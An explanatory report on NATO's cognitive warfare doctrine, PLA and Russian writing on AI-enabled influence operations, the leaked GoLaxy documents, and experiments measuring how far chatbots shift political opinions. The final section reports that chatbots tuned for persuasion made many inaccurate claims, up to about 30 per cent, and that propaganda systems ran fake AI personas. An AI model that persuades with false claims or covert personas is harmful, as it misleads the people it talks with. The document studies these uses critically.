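# Cognitive warfare doctrine and AI-enabled persuasion and disinformation

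## NATO's concept of cognitive warfare and the dispute over it

Cognitive warfare is NATO's term for a contest, by military and non-military means, to gain advantage by affecting how people think and decide. The alliance began exploring the idea in 2020 and had an approved concept under that name by 2025. The term covers old practices such as propaganda and deception, as well as the newer ones of profiling people from their personal data, filling social media with disinformation (false or misleading content spread to deceive), and using generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video on request) to write and target the messages. Chinese military writers call their counterpart cognitive domain operations.

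Supporters of the term hold that governments overlook a form of attack because it causes no visible damage. Critics reply that strategists have had names for this since at least the 1940s, and that calling persuasion "warfare" encourages soldiers to enter political arguments at home. *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, a systematic review, traces the earliest use of the term to 1996 but finds that 94 per cent of the scholarly work has appeared since 2021.

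### The military vocabulary

NATO formally recognizes five domains in which it plans and conducts operations: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. If it added a sixth, planners would have to write doctrine for it, and governments would have to provide the people, training and equipment.

Militaries already have terms for most of what they do to influence people. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a report the alliance's Chief Scientist issued in December 2025, describes psychological operations (PsyOps) as planned activities that use communication and other means to shift the perceptions, attitudes and behaviour of an approved audience. Information operations (InfoOps) is the staff function that coordinates activities meant to affect an audience's will, understanding and capability. Strategic communications aligns PsyOps, InfoOps and public affairs with the alliance's aims.

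*Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) uses an imagined campaign to show how PsyOps, InfoOps and strategic communications fit together. It was written by Tanna Krewson, the architect of NATO's cognitive warfare concept, and Peter Clarke, one of the main writers of NATO's strategic communications doctrine. In the campaign, a force tries to break an enemy's will by bombarding a position while leaflets tell the soldiers there that their commanders have abandoned them. PsyOps staff write and deliver the leaflets. InfoOps staff decide that it is worth making the soldiers feel abandoned, and coordinate the bombardment to make the abandonment seem real. Strategic communications doctrine governs whether to do any of it. Much of the argument over cognitive warfare is about whether it adds anything to the work these staffs already do.

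### Du Cluzel's study

François du Cluzel (2021) wrote his 45-page study between June and November 2020 for the Innovation Hub of Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops future concepts. Part of his task was to give the head of that command arguments for or against making the human mind an operational domain. According to a disclaimer near the front, the contents "strictly reflect the discussions held on the Innovation Hub forums" and may not be quoted as an official statement. *Defining Cognitive Warfare* dates the concept's formal adoption in NATO doctrine to 2020, but by NATO's own account the Hub had only begun to explore the subject then.

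Du Cluzel mainly contrasts cognitive warfare with information warfare, which he describes as an effort to control the flow of information, mostly in support of fighting. Cognitive warfare, in his account, targets how people think rather than what they think. His best example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when so much text appeared, some of it deliberately slanted, that readers lost confidence in it, wanted the matter closed, and fell back on their biases. An adversary who could cause this on purpose would damage trust without needing anyone to believe a particular lie, and du Cluzel considers trust (in elections, in institutions, between allies) the real target. He also thinks people now contribute much to such campaigns themselves by handing over data and passing material on, whereas the audience for older propaganda only received it.

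The distinction is real, but du Cluzel does not keep to it. Much of what he then describes is disinformation that plays on what its targets already fear or believe, which is an attack on what they think. He also grants that warfare has always exploited the weaknesses of human judgement, so what is new is mostly speed and reach.

Du Cluzel says little about artificial intelligence. He notes that automated tools let people with no technical background distort information, mentions deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video that show real people saying or doing things they did not), and expects AI to give propagandists "radically enhanced capabilities to manipulate human minds". He made this forecast two years before ChatGPT came out, and he gives no measurements of how persuasive any AI system was.

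Du Cluzel relies heavily on Cambridge Analytica for evidence that data can give access to people's minds. The political consultancy harvested the data of millions of Facebook users and sold voter targeting to campaigns, and he writes that its profiling gave it "a window into the minds of people". The firm did misuse personal data, but its power to steer voters with that data was mainly a sales pitch. Britain's Information Commissioner ended a long investigation of the firm in October 2020, while du Cluzel was still writing, and concluded that it had mostly used familiar methods and commonly available technology. Its models probably did much worse on people outside the data that trained them, and some of its own staff had doubted their accuracy.

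Du Cluzel devotes a chapter to brain science as a weapon. He defines neuroweapons as products of neuroscience that augment or degrade the nervous system, and says they might alter memory, sleep, impulse control, mood, trust and decision-making. His examples are old ones, such as nerve gas, amphetamines, sedatives and sleep deprivation. He adds that spreading "emotionally provocative information" could count as well, but that would make even a leaflet a neuroweapon, and the category would be too broad to be useful. Early in the study he asserts that evidence exists of a growing arsenal of such weapons aimed at military personnel, but he cites none there.

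His bibliography lists an essay on these threats by the neuroscientist James Giordano. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, Giordano recalls working on NATO's initial studies from 2018, which maintained that cognitive warfare was not merely "PSYOPS with better tools". Brain science mattered to that claim because, without it, much of what distinguishes cognitive warfare from PSYOPS is better tools.

Du Cluzel's main recommendation, which later writers tend to get wrong, was that NATO adopt a *human* domain as its sixth. He called a cognitive domain "too restrictive", following August Cole and Hervé Le Guyader, who held that the human domain contains cognition along with everything else that shapes individuals and structures societies. He added to the confusion when he defined the human domain by the targeting of "cognitive capacities" and wrote of the "cognitive domain" throughout his conclusion.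 Le Guyader later published a chapter called "Cognitive Domain: A Sixth Domain of Operations". As late as September 2026, Robert Green, an independent researcher, wrote in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* that NATO's scientists had called cognition a proposed sixth domain. The scientists actually write that NATO does not recognise cognition as a domain, and they treat cognitive warfare as cutting across the existing five.

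### From a forum study to an approved concept

NATO took up cognitive warfare but did not add a sixth domain. In June 2021, French hosts held its first scientific meeting on the subject in Bordeaux. The same year, the NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept, a long-range statement of how the alliance intends to keep its military edge, made "cognitive superiority" one of five priorities for development. There, the term means understanding the environment and the adversary well enough for commanders to anticipate, think, decide and act. In 2022, the alliance's Science and Technology Board named cognitive warfare a strategic research challenge. By April 2025, NATO counted twenty research activities on it, involving more than 200 experts from 26 allied and partner nations. Only six of the twenty are open to the public, which limits what outsiders can check.

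Allied Command Transformation published an exploratory definition in 2023. The approved concept carries a different one.

| | Exploratory concept, 2023 | Approved concept, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | "Activities conducted in synchronization with other Instruments of Power" | "the fight for cognitive superiority" |
| What it involves | "influencing, protecting, or disrupting individual and group cognition" | "deliberate, synchronized military and non-military activities throughout the continuum of competition" |
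| What it is for | affecting attitudes and behaviour, to gain advantage over an adversary | to "gain, maintain and protect cognitive advantage" |

Instruments of power are the diplomatic, economic and military means a state can use on others. The continuum of competition runs from peacetime rivalry to open war.

Between 2023 and 2025, NATO's definition of cognitive warfare changed from something a military does to a contest that goes on whether or not NATO joins in. The newer definition also replaces attitudes and behaviour, which researchers can at least try to measure, with "cognitive advantage". It is nearly circular, because it defines cognitive warfare as the fight for cognitive superiority and the aim of its activities as cognitive advantage. Not everyone has adopted the change. *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, from the newsletter 360isr, builds on the 2023 text and treats the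 term as a name for deliberate activities.

NATO's scientists do not entirely agree on what the work is for. They describe their studies as purely defensive, but in the foreword the Chief Scientist, Steen Søndergaard, writes about investing in "our ability to defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare". He also cites "advanced Artificial Intelligence tools" as a reason for urgency, which gives AI more prominence than it had in 2020. Cognitive neuroscience remains a research question, as one of seven fields in which NATO wants more knowledge, alongside psychology, social science and a broad category for enabling technologies.

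The United States has no public definition of cognitive warfare. In the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to define the term by 31 March 2026 and to explain how it relates to existing concepts such as psychological operations. Nearly four months after the deadline, Green wrote that nothing public had appeared, in an essay that Small Wars Journal ran on 9 September. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?*, Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer who has written concepts for the service's information activities, explains that legislators cared about the term because labels affect how money is allocated in a department with a budget of more than a trillion dollars.

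Green's own proposed definition centres on the profiling of personal data. In his account, cognitive warfare tailors the message to each person, whereas older propaganda sent everyone the same one, and generative AI can now do this tailoring across millions of profiles. This would at least give the term a clear boundary, because it would exclude leaflets. But the definition also depends on tailored messages working much better than untailored ones, which Green assumes without testing.

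### What the term adds

Frank Hoffman's survey of the field, *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025), found no common understanding of the term and no agreement that a human or cognitive domain exists. One reason is the term's breadth. In 1970 the theorist Giovanni Sartori warned against what political scientists call conceptual stretching, in which a term distinguishes less as people apply it to more cases. The 2023 exploratory concept can be criticised for this. It listed means ranging from physical force and newspapers to social media, gaming, deepfakes and neuroweapons, and effects ranging from slowing a commander's decision to polarising a society. Lists this broad make it hard to say which hostile acts count as cognitive warfare. Hybrid warfare, an older label for combining military and non-military pressure, already includes many of the same activities.

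Krewson and Clarke answer that an act belongs to cognitive warfare if its primary objective includes "not just what people think, but how they think". In their example, a commander who destroys a bridge to cut a supply route may also lead local people to doubt that their government can protect them, but that doubt is a by-product. Destroying the bridge would be cognitive warfare if the commander did it because of what its loss would mean to those people.

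The test distinguishes the two commanders by their intentions, which the people under the bombs cannot see, so a government cannot readily use it to tell whether it is facing cognitive warfare. The second commander may not even pass the test. Townspeople who conclude from a wrecked bridge that their government is weak have changed what they think, on fair evidence, but not necessarily how they think. If that is enough, a siege or a nuclear threat also qualifies. Krewson and Clarke seem to accept this broad reading, which would make most of war cognitive warfare, when they call deterrence "itself a cognitive effect". Du Cluzel had already written that all warfare comes down to a clash of wills.

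Krewson and Clarke might reply that the breadth is intended. They compare leaflets and disinformation to a torpedo in submarine warfare, which is an instrument rather than the fight itself. But submarine warfare is identifiable by its vessels and its physical setting, and cognitive warfare has no clear equivalent of either. They also call cognitive warfare a "battlespace", defined in the way that land or air warfare is, which comes close to restoring the domain that NATO declined to recognise.

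Defenders of the concept have a better answer to the objection that this is hybrid warfare renamed. They say hybrid warfare describes how an attacker combines instruments, while cognitive warfare describes what the attacker aims them at. When someone disables a power network, it is useful to ask whether the target was the network itself or the public's confidence in the government. But an analyst can ask that question without declaring a new kind of warfare.

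In *Military Leadership in the Age of Cognitive Warfare*, Mikko Salminen of Finland's National Defence University accepts that technology keeps offering more efficient ways to influence people, but calls it "debatable" whether that justifies a new type of war. Following Matt Armstrong's *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test* (2025), he asks what the term "cognitive warfare" adds to "political warfare". The American diplomat George Kennan used the latter in 1948 for all the means short of war that a nation can employ to reach its objectives, including alliances, Marshall Plan aid and covert propaganda. Armstrong thinks cognitive warfare is political warfare with most of its tools removed. He argues that adversaries target the mind as a means to a political result.

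Part of Armstrong's criticism does not apply to NATO. He was answering Hoffman, whose starting definition centres on "targeted and tailored messages", whereas NATO's includes non-military activity of every sort. It is hard to fault the same concept for being both too wide and too narrow. His other criticism is harder to dismiss. When a military headquarters leads the discussion, a political problem gets treated as a military one, and political leaders are free to leave it to the military.

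### "Warfare" and disagreement at home

The word "warfare" matters most when the target population is one's own. If citizens' beliefs are treated as contested ground, their disagreements start to look like enemy action. The 2023 exploratory concept observed a surge of anti-establishment populism in many member states and suggested that growing support for it might, in some instances, reflect successful attacks by adversaries. That may be so, but a voter who distrusts her government for her own reasons looks much like one influenced by a foreign campaign, and it is not the military's job to find out which she is.

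Krewson (2025), in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, concedes that the term "warfare" is "somewhat misleading", because most of the exposure is in civil society, where military strength alone is of little use. She and Clarke have since proposed that national, civilian institutions defend the domestic sphere (the "Sovereign Shield"), because, they argue, armed forces that supervised their own citizens' opinions would have given up the democracy they are there to protect. The military side (the "Alliance Sword") would address only foreign audiences. It would communicate with foreign publics openly and under its own name, and would use deception only against military opponents.

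This answer addresses the most serious part of the worry, but some of it remains. Krewson and Clarke still want military resources to support the Shield, under rules that nobody has yet written. Krewson also stresses that information has no borders, so what the Sword sends abroad can reach Americans. The American public has been wary of this kind of work even when support for the military was high. Livieratos cites a CBS poll from February 2002, five months after the September 11 attacks, in which 74 per cent disapproved of government disinformation. Around the same time, a single unproven allegation that a new Pentagon office would plant false stories in foreign media led to its closure.

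### How much evidence there is

Krewson writes in her 2025 article that only 2–15 per cent of human thinking "is driven by logical reasoning", and that emotions, instincts and unconscious processes influence "the remaining 85–90%". The remainder should be 85–98 per cent, and she acknowledges that people debate the statistics. Her endnotes cite Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) and a 2013 article by Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, but give no page for the figure in either. Both works deal with dual-process theory, which separates fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. That distinction does not yield a percentage, because calculating one would require defining a single thought and then counting thoughts.

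The number should not count as evidence in the argument, and it would prove little even if it were right, because a quick judgement is not necessarily easy for a foreign power to steer. People recognise a friend's face automatically, for example, but they also become suspicious of a bad salesman automatically.

Krewson and Clarke are much more careful about whether influence operations work. They write that the empirical record for operations "of every flavor is thin". Their favoured cases are Britain's exposure of Russian military intelligence after the Salisbury poisoning in 2018 and the release of intelligence before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both stripped Russia of deniability, but they admit that neither prevented the invasion. They therefore base their case on disrupting and burdening adversaries, which they call "a lower bar than changing minds". They argue that an authoritarian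 government that has to police its own information space has less effort to spare for anyone else's.

It is lower, but somebody still has to show that the adversary spent the effort and did less elsewhere as a result. Livieratos doubts that militaries will ever measure such things well. To show that an operation delayed an enemy commander's decision, they would have to know when he would otherwise have made it, which nobody can observe. Congress cut the US military's information operations budget by 74 per cent between 2009 and 2015, during two wars, partly because it could not track the spending effectively. Livieratos thinks the operations may still have large effects that will never show up in a measurement. That could be true, but it would be equally true of hostile operations against NATO countries, which makes it hard to support the heading under which Krewson and Clarke open their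 article, "The Fight We Are Already Losing".

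## What Chinese and Russian military writings show about plans for AI

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) developed its own version of cognitive warfare, partly from reading American doctrine and partly from fear that the United States was using such methods against the Communist Party. China has released no formal doctrine on it, so outsiders rely on textbooks, journal articles, newspaper essays and patents, and more recently on procurement notices and leaked company files.

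### From the three warfares to the cognitive domain

In the early and mid-2000s the PLA grouped its methods of influence as the "three warfares". Psychological warfare targets enemy leaders and troops, public opinion warfare targets the enemy's wider population and opinion abroad, and legal warfare uses the law to justify China's actions and discredit those of its opponents. *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2023), a study for the research organisation RAND, found PLA authors describing psychological warfare as a cycle of five steps. The attacker collects information about a target, makes content to suit the target, delivers it, waits for the target to absorb it, and measures the result to adjust the next attempt.

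AI can clearly help an attacker with collecting, writing, delivering and measuring, but what happens inside the target's head is harder to influence. Zeng Huafeng, a theorist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, called it the "most uncontrolled link" in the process. The PLA's practical writing mostly deals with the attacker's own steps, and its strangest writing is about controlling what happens in the target's mind.

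In 2001 a Pentagon report to Congress on networked warfare divided war into physical, information and cognitive domains, and PLA writers later adopted this division. The physical domain covers troops and weapons, the information domain covers data and the systems that carry it, and the cognitive domain covers perception, belief and judgement. As Beauchamp-Mustafaga recounted in *Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019), the PLA's first articles on the subject, in 2005, were mainly about how commanders make decisions in wartime. The Iranian protests of 2009 and then the Arab Spring persuaded Chinese officers that Washington was using social media to bring down governments. In 2014 Zeng and his colleague Shi Haiming published a book on "command of the mind" that treated whole societies as the battlefield. From about 2016 writers in PLA journals discussed using this approach against other countries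 in peacetime, and by the end of the decade cognitive domain operations had become the PLA's main concept for influence work online.

The concept is also part of a larger plan for the armed forces. Chinese leaders describe modernisation as moving from mechanisation to "informatization" (networks and data) and then to "intelligentization", building AI into how the military decides and fights. PLA authors argue that influencing minds will matter more as machines take over the fighting. In a 2019 article on political work, one of them reasoned that if unmanned weapons do most of the fighting and few soldiers die, destroying the enemy's forces will no longer settle the war, so both sides will target the minds of each other's commanders and public. Beauchamp-Mustafaga points out that it is unclear whether such authors think human decisions are becoming more important or only that technology is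 making them easier to influence.

*Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga's (2024) testimony to a US congressional commission, calls cognitive domain operations the most prominent concept behind the PLA's current online influence work. It attributes the broader claim that the mind is the new focus of warfare to a group of researchers who often specialise in influence, and says this is not yet the PLA's official view. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, lists space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence as new domains of warfare, but not cognition. Elsewhere, however, its account of joint operations includes a domain whose Chinese name can mean either "knowledge" or "cognitive". The PLA's position looks a little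 like NATO's, which uses the concept without recognising the domain. The Pentagon is more confident about the concept's standing, and wrote in its December 2025 report on China that Beijing "almost certainly" considers these operations a key part of its pressure on Taiwan (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025).

### Brain control and social media

PLA authors often sort their ambitions for the cognitive domain into four aims. "Reading the brain" means finding out what other people are thinking, and "controlling the brain" means influencing or directing their thoughts and behaviour. "Resembling the brain" means designing better computers modelled on the brain, and "strengthening the brain" means improving their own side's performance.

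The subject gets its alarming reputation from the writing on control. In 2020 Guo Yunfei, then president of the PLA's Information Engineering University, wrote in the *PLA Daily* that electrical, magnetic and other stimuli might interfere with enemy soldiers' brains, with results such as changed orders and dropped weapons. A year earlier, two researchers at a state electronics company had imagined "brain hackers" who would implant signals such as "escape" and "surrender".

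The evidence behind these articles is much more modest. Guo cites work that used brain scans to reconstruct images a person had seen, and Zeng cites an Australian headband that tracks the wearer's attention. Both require the subject's cooperation, which an enemy commander will not give. Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that PLA authors do not address this problem. Some weapons they classify as brain control do exist, such as lasers that dazzle and microwave beams that cause pain, but making someone run away does not change what he believes. Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, judges the boldest ideas, such as directly manipulating senior decision-makers, "largely theoretical". He found that *PLA Daily* essays on military theory from 2023 and 2024 mostly discussed AI for situational awareness, decision support and unmanned weapons, and that their discussions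 of cognitive operations mainly concerned mass persuasion.

The work on social media is more mundane and more credible. In 2018 computer engineers at Base 311, the PLA's only known operational unit dedicated to influence operations, published an article on the equipment such operations would need. They discussed Facebook, Twitter and LINE, a messaging service popular in Taiwan, and admitted that the PLA had done "little research" on the technology for working on mainstream platforms. They also had a less practical idea, which was to try subliminal messages. In 2017 a graduate student wrote about how to sound Taiwanese on a Taiwanese bulletin board. Jamestown Foundation's *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions* describes a 2022 master's thesis that translated part of a Vietnamese book on military culture so that the PLA could "better conduct cognitive domain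 operations against Vietnam".

Generative AI interested PLA researchers because they were dissatisfied with the PLA's existing online posts. In 2019, Li Bicheng, a researcher who had spent his career at PLA institutions, wrote with a colleague from Base 311 that these posts were mechanical and ignored personality, occupation and age, so platforms easily identified and deleted them. Li already wanted software that would write and place posts by itself, three years before ChatGPT was released.

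### What PLA authors wrote after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but PLA publications took little notice of it until March 2023. Most of the writers Beauchamp-Mustafaga surveyed for his testimony then discussed using it for things the PLA already did or wanted to do. An April 2023 article, co-written by a researcher at an institute that supplies command systems to the PLA, predicted that accounts run by a language model could maintain a personality and a set of opinions through long conversations, and become "cognitive shaping tools" that nobody notices. In June, four other writers expected the software to infer people's preferences from their data and tailor messages to them, which they called "precision cognitive attacks". They also thought it would divide a society into closed groups more cheaply than older methods, and with less risk of detection. Robert Green's proposed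 American definition of cognitive warfare depends on the same expectation about tailored messages.

PLA authors also discuss hidden bias in AI models, mostly as a threat to China. They fear that people who use a chatbot trained on Western text will absorb Western values without realising it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found nobody in the PLA proposing that China build slanted models for foreigners, but he added that China's censorship rules would probably make its public models favour the party's positions anyway. This matters more now that developers in many countries use models that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek give away.

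Chinese military writers named sensible obstacles to using generative AI. Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, wrote in March 2023 that it should be neither underestimated nor overestimated, and pointed to problems with training data, people's confidence in the models and the models' lack of transparency. Another article noted that AI struggles with puns and historical allusions and makes things up. An April 2023 article reported an estimate that Chinese companies were two or three years behind ChatGPT. That gap has since narrowed a great deal, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes China as competitive with the United States in large language models.

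Politics may be a more lasting obstacle. Chinese propagandists have to stay within approved talking points even when they work covertly, and a model without strict filters may write something forbidden. Some Chinese experts recounted asking ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from and getting the answer "China". Officials who automate their posts are responsible for text they have not read, and stricter filters would probably make the model worse at writing propaganda.

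In February 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga had no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations, although other parts of the Chinese state seemed to be starting to. He thought the lack of evidence could reflect the limits of open sources, slow adoption, or a decision that the technology was not worth pursuing. A lack of ability was probably not the reason, because he considered even the original ChatGPT more than adequate for the PLA's basic needs.

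### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement notices give more detail about the PLA's plans. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA sought an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, replace the faces of people in videos, and generate whole scenes with sound. In others, it sought a tool that would use a language model to study targets across the internet, a simulator to show how information and opinion spread through social networks, and ways to detect deepfakes. The PLA also requested portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet, so some of this technology seems to be meant for use on China's own citizens.

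Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA "is investing in" tools to manipulate public opinion. This goes slightly further than the requests support, since a buyer may ask for something that no supplier can deliver. Most of the requests in the collection had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual notices, because the notices are sensitive and no longer online, but they invite readers to contact them about sources. The requests are still firmer evidence than an essay, because somebody in the PLA wrote a specification and was prepared to pay for the result.

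Other records show the military adopting generative AI for different purposes. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cites procurement documents in which the PLA adopts DeepSeek's models for command and intelligence, though some of its institutions remain sceptical. In *Artificial Eyes*, the security company Recorded Future likewise thinks the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work. Using a language model to read foreign news and social media makes an army better at the first of the five steps, but doesn't mean it has automated the rest.

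### The GoLaxy documents

The most detailed evidence is in 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing data and AI firm that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to the documents in April 2025, and Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson have since released them in an online archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

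Some of the pages are sales material that GoLaxy's team apparently prepared for leaders of the Academy. They promote a "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System" that would follow political events, identify influential people, write content for particular audiences and post it through hundreds of lifelike fake accounts. The company claims to have screened 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users and found about 3,000 key actors among them. These details come from an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, which The Online Citizen summarised in *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

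GoLaxy's working files are better evidence than its pitch, and they mostly show surveillance. They include 170 profiles of Taiwanese politicians, a database with about 23 million household registration records (roughly one for every person in Taiwan), and a weekly report that tracked 634,448 items of online content before Taiwan's January 2024 election. One project overview lists Base 311 among GoLaxy's active clients, along with China's internet regulator and its Taiwan Affairs Office. The files also contain a plan for at least 100 virtual personas who could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English, and an admission that creating convincing fake accounts that platforms would not detect was still a bottleneck.

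Accounts of the American material differ. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports profiles of at least 117 sitting US lawmakers, while The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports profiles of at least 117 Republican members of Congress. The Online Citizen describes data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. Someone may have mistaken the number of the Congress for a number of people. Compiling a file on a politician is different from running an operation against him, and much of the information in such files is public.

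Very little of the influence work has outside confirmation. Doublethink Lab identified four social media accounts that it confidently attributes to GoLaxy, partly because engineers named in the documents had followed or befriended two of them. Goldstein and Benson nevertheless wrote in an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy "is already undertaking such operations". In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) more cautiously reports that the accounts researchers found were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns, and that fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing.

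GoLaxy denied the allegations when The New York Times approached it, and did not answer The Record's request for more detail. Goldstein says that pages began to disappear from GoLaxy's website almost immediately, including a section on its government relationships. The company might have removed them even if the allegations were false. Ohlberg found that GoLaxy had earlier publicly named security and military bodies among its customers, so the evidence for its client list does not come from the leak alone.

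Her report also helps explain why GoLaxy's results fall so far short of its pitch. The company belongs to a large domestic industry that sells Chinese local governments, courts, hospitals and universities the means to track online complaints and steer discussion. It was marketing such a monitoring system by 2009. In China, censors can remove whatever hired commenters fail to drown out, but GoLaxy has no censors on foreign platforms, which are trying to remove it. Like Cambridge Analytica, the company had a strong incentive to tell customers that it could change opinions, and the leak contains no good measurement of whether it did.

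### Reflexive control and information confrontation

Soviet researchers had a theory of this sort of influence decades before the PLA wrote about cognition. In the 1960s Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematician and psychologist, began to model conflict as a contest in which each side acts on its own view of the situation, including its view of how the other side sees it. One side can then work out what its opponent would have to believe to choose, by the opponent's own reasoning, the move that suits the first side, and arrange for the opponent to believe it. Lefebvre called this reflexive control. For example, if a general always sends his reserves to wherever a landing looks likely, an enemy who knows this can stage preparations in the wrong place, and the general will reason correctly from a false premise. The Allies did much the same to German commanders before the Normandy landings in 1944.

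The Russian military's broader term is "information confrontation", which covers attacks on an opponent's networks and on the minds of its leaders and population, in both peace and war. In a 2011 statement, Russia's Defence Ministry included in information war the act of forcing a state into decisions that serve its opponent, which is close to Lefebvre's idea. According to The Washington Times (2025), reflexive control can also work on computer systems that help commanders make decisions, including emerging AI systems. This is a reasonable extension of the theory, since data that would not deceive an experienced officer might well deceive a program that advises him.

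Analysts disagree about how far the theory of reflexive control guides what Russia does. Some think it explains much of Russia's conduct, while sceptics attribute the same events to ordinary deception and opportunism. The dispute is hard to settle because the planning documents are secret and almost any mistake by an opponent can look afterwards like a success for reflexive control. The method requires an accurate model of how the other side thinks. Russia's leaders seem to have had a poor one in February 2022, when they expected Ukraine to collapse quickly.

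### What the texts can prove

Essays, tenders and sales documents are good evidence of what officers and contractors want and how they imagine AI would provide it, but not of whether anyone's mind changed. Someone who writes an essay on brain control may also be an outlier competing for funds, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not tell from the literature how many of these writers were outliers.

These texts could be dangerous even if the methods they describe do not work. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought most of the new techniques he surveyed were unlikely to change China's strategic behaviour much. But he worried that Chinese leaders might come to believe they could predict or steer an enemy's decisions, take risks in a crisis because of that belief, and respond unpredictably when the enemy did something else.

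Each side also uses the other's writing as proof of the threat. PLA writers took the concept of a cognitive domain from American documents. One PLA article misreported a US Army manual as being about gaining the advantage in that domain, apparently because its writers had relied on other PLA articles. A Chinese article from July 2023 argued that Washington was building an "influence machine" to subvert other countries from within.

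American military writers do the same in reverse. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, from the US Marine Corps University, warns that the Communist Party seeks to conquer the people of Taiwan "through brain control". Some of the menace may come from the translation, because the Chinese term *zhinaoquan* can mean "brain control", but Beauchamp-Mustafaga translates it as "mind superiority", by analogy with air and sea superiority. NATO calls its own goal "cognitive superiority".

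## Experiments on how far AI changes people's minds

NATO's early writers on cognitive warfare and the PLA's theorists expected AI to be good at changing minds, but offered no measurements. Researchers have since measured this many times, mostly by paying people to argue with a chatbot.

### How a persuasion experiment works

In a typical experiment, people rate how far they agree with a statement, such as a policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each person to talk with a persuader or to join a control group, whose members have no conversation or chat about a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the conversation with the persuader.

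Researchers usually report that difference in percentage points. A ten-point effect on a rating scale means that the average rating moved ten points, not that one person in ten changed sides. Good studies also question the same people again weeks or months later, because opinions often drift back.

Earlier experiments mostly used text. In 2024, for instance, Josh Goldstein and colleagues found that articles by GPT-3, a model released in 2020, persuaded Americans almost as well as real foreign propaganda did. Researchers have since moved on to studying conversation.

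### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about nine points. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, changed people's opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

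The researchers randomly varied the instructions they gave the models. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that campaigners value, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

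Bigger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained them after the initial stage mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade a person most. Using it to choose replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o, and a contractor like GoLaxy could afford to do the same.

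Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

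The false claims were probably a by-product of producing so many facts. A model that has to produce twenty in a few minutes probably runs out of accurate ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

### Voters and their candidates

People may hold their choice of candidate more firmly than their views on a policy they rarely think about. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could change that choice before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to a summary on the website Brewminate, Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her,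 and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the average shift was about ten points. The American shifts may have been smaller because voters there had probably already heard most of what a chatbot could tell them about Donald Trump.

These effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements, and roughly a third of the shift lasted more than a month. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 19,145 people. Of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

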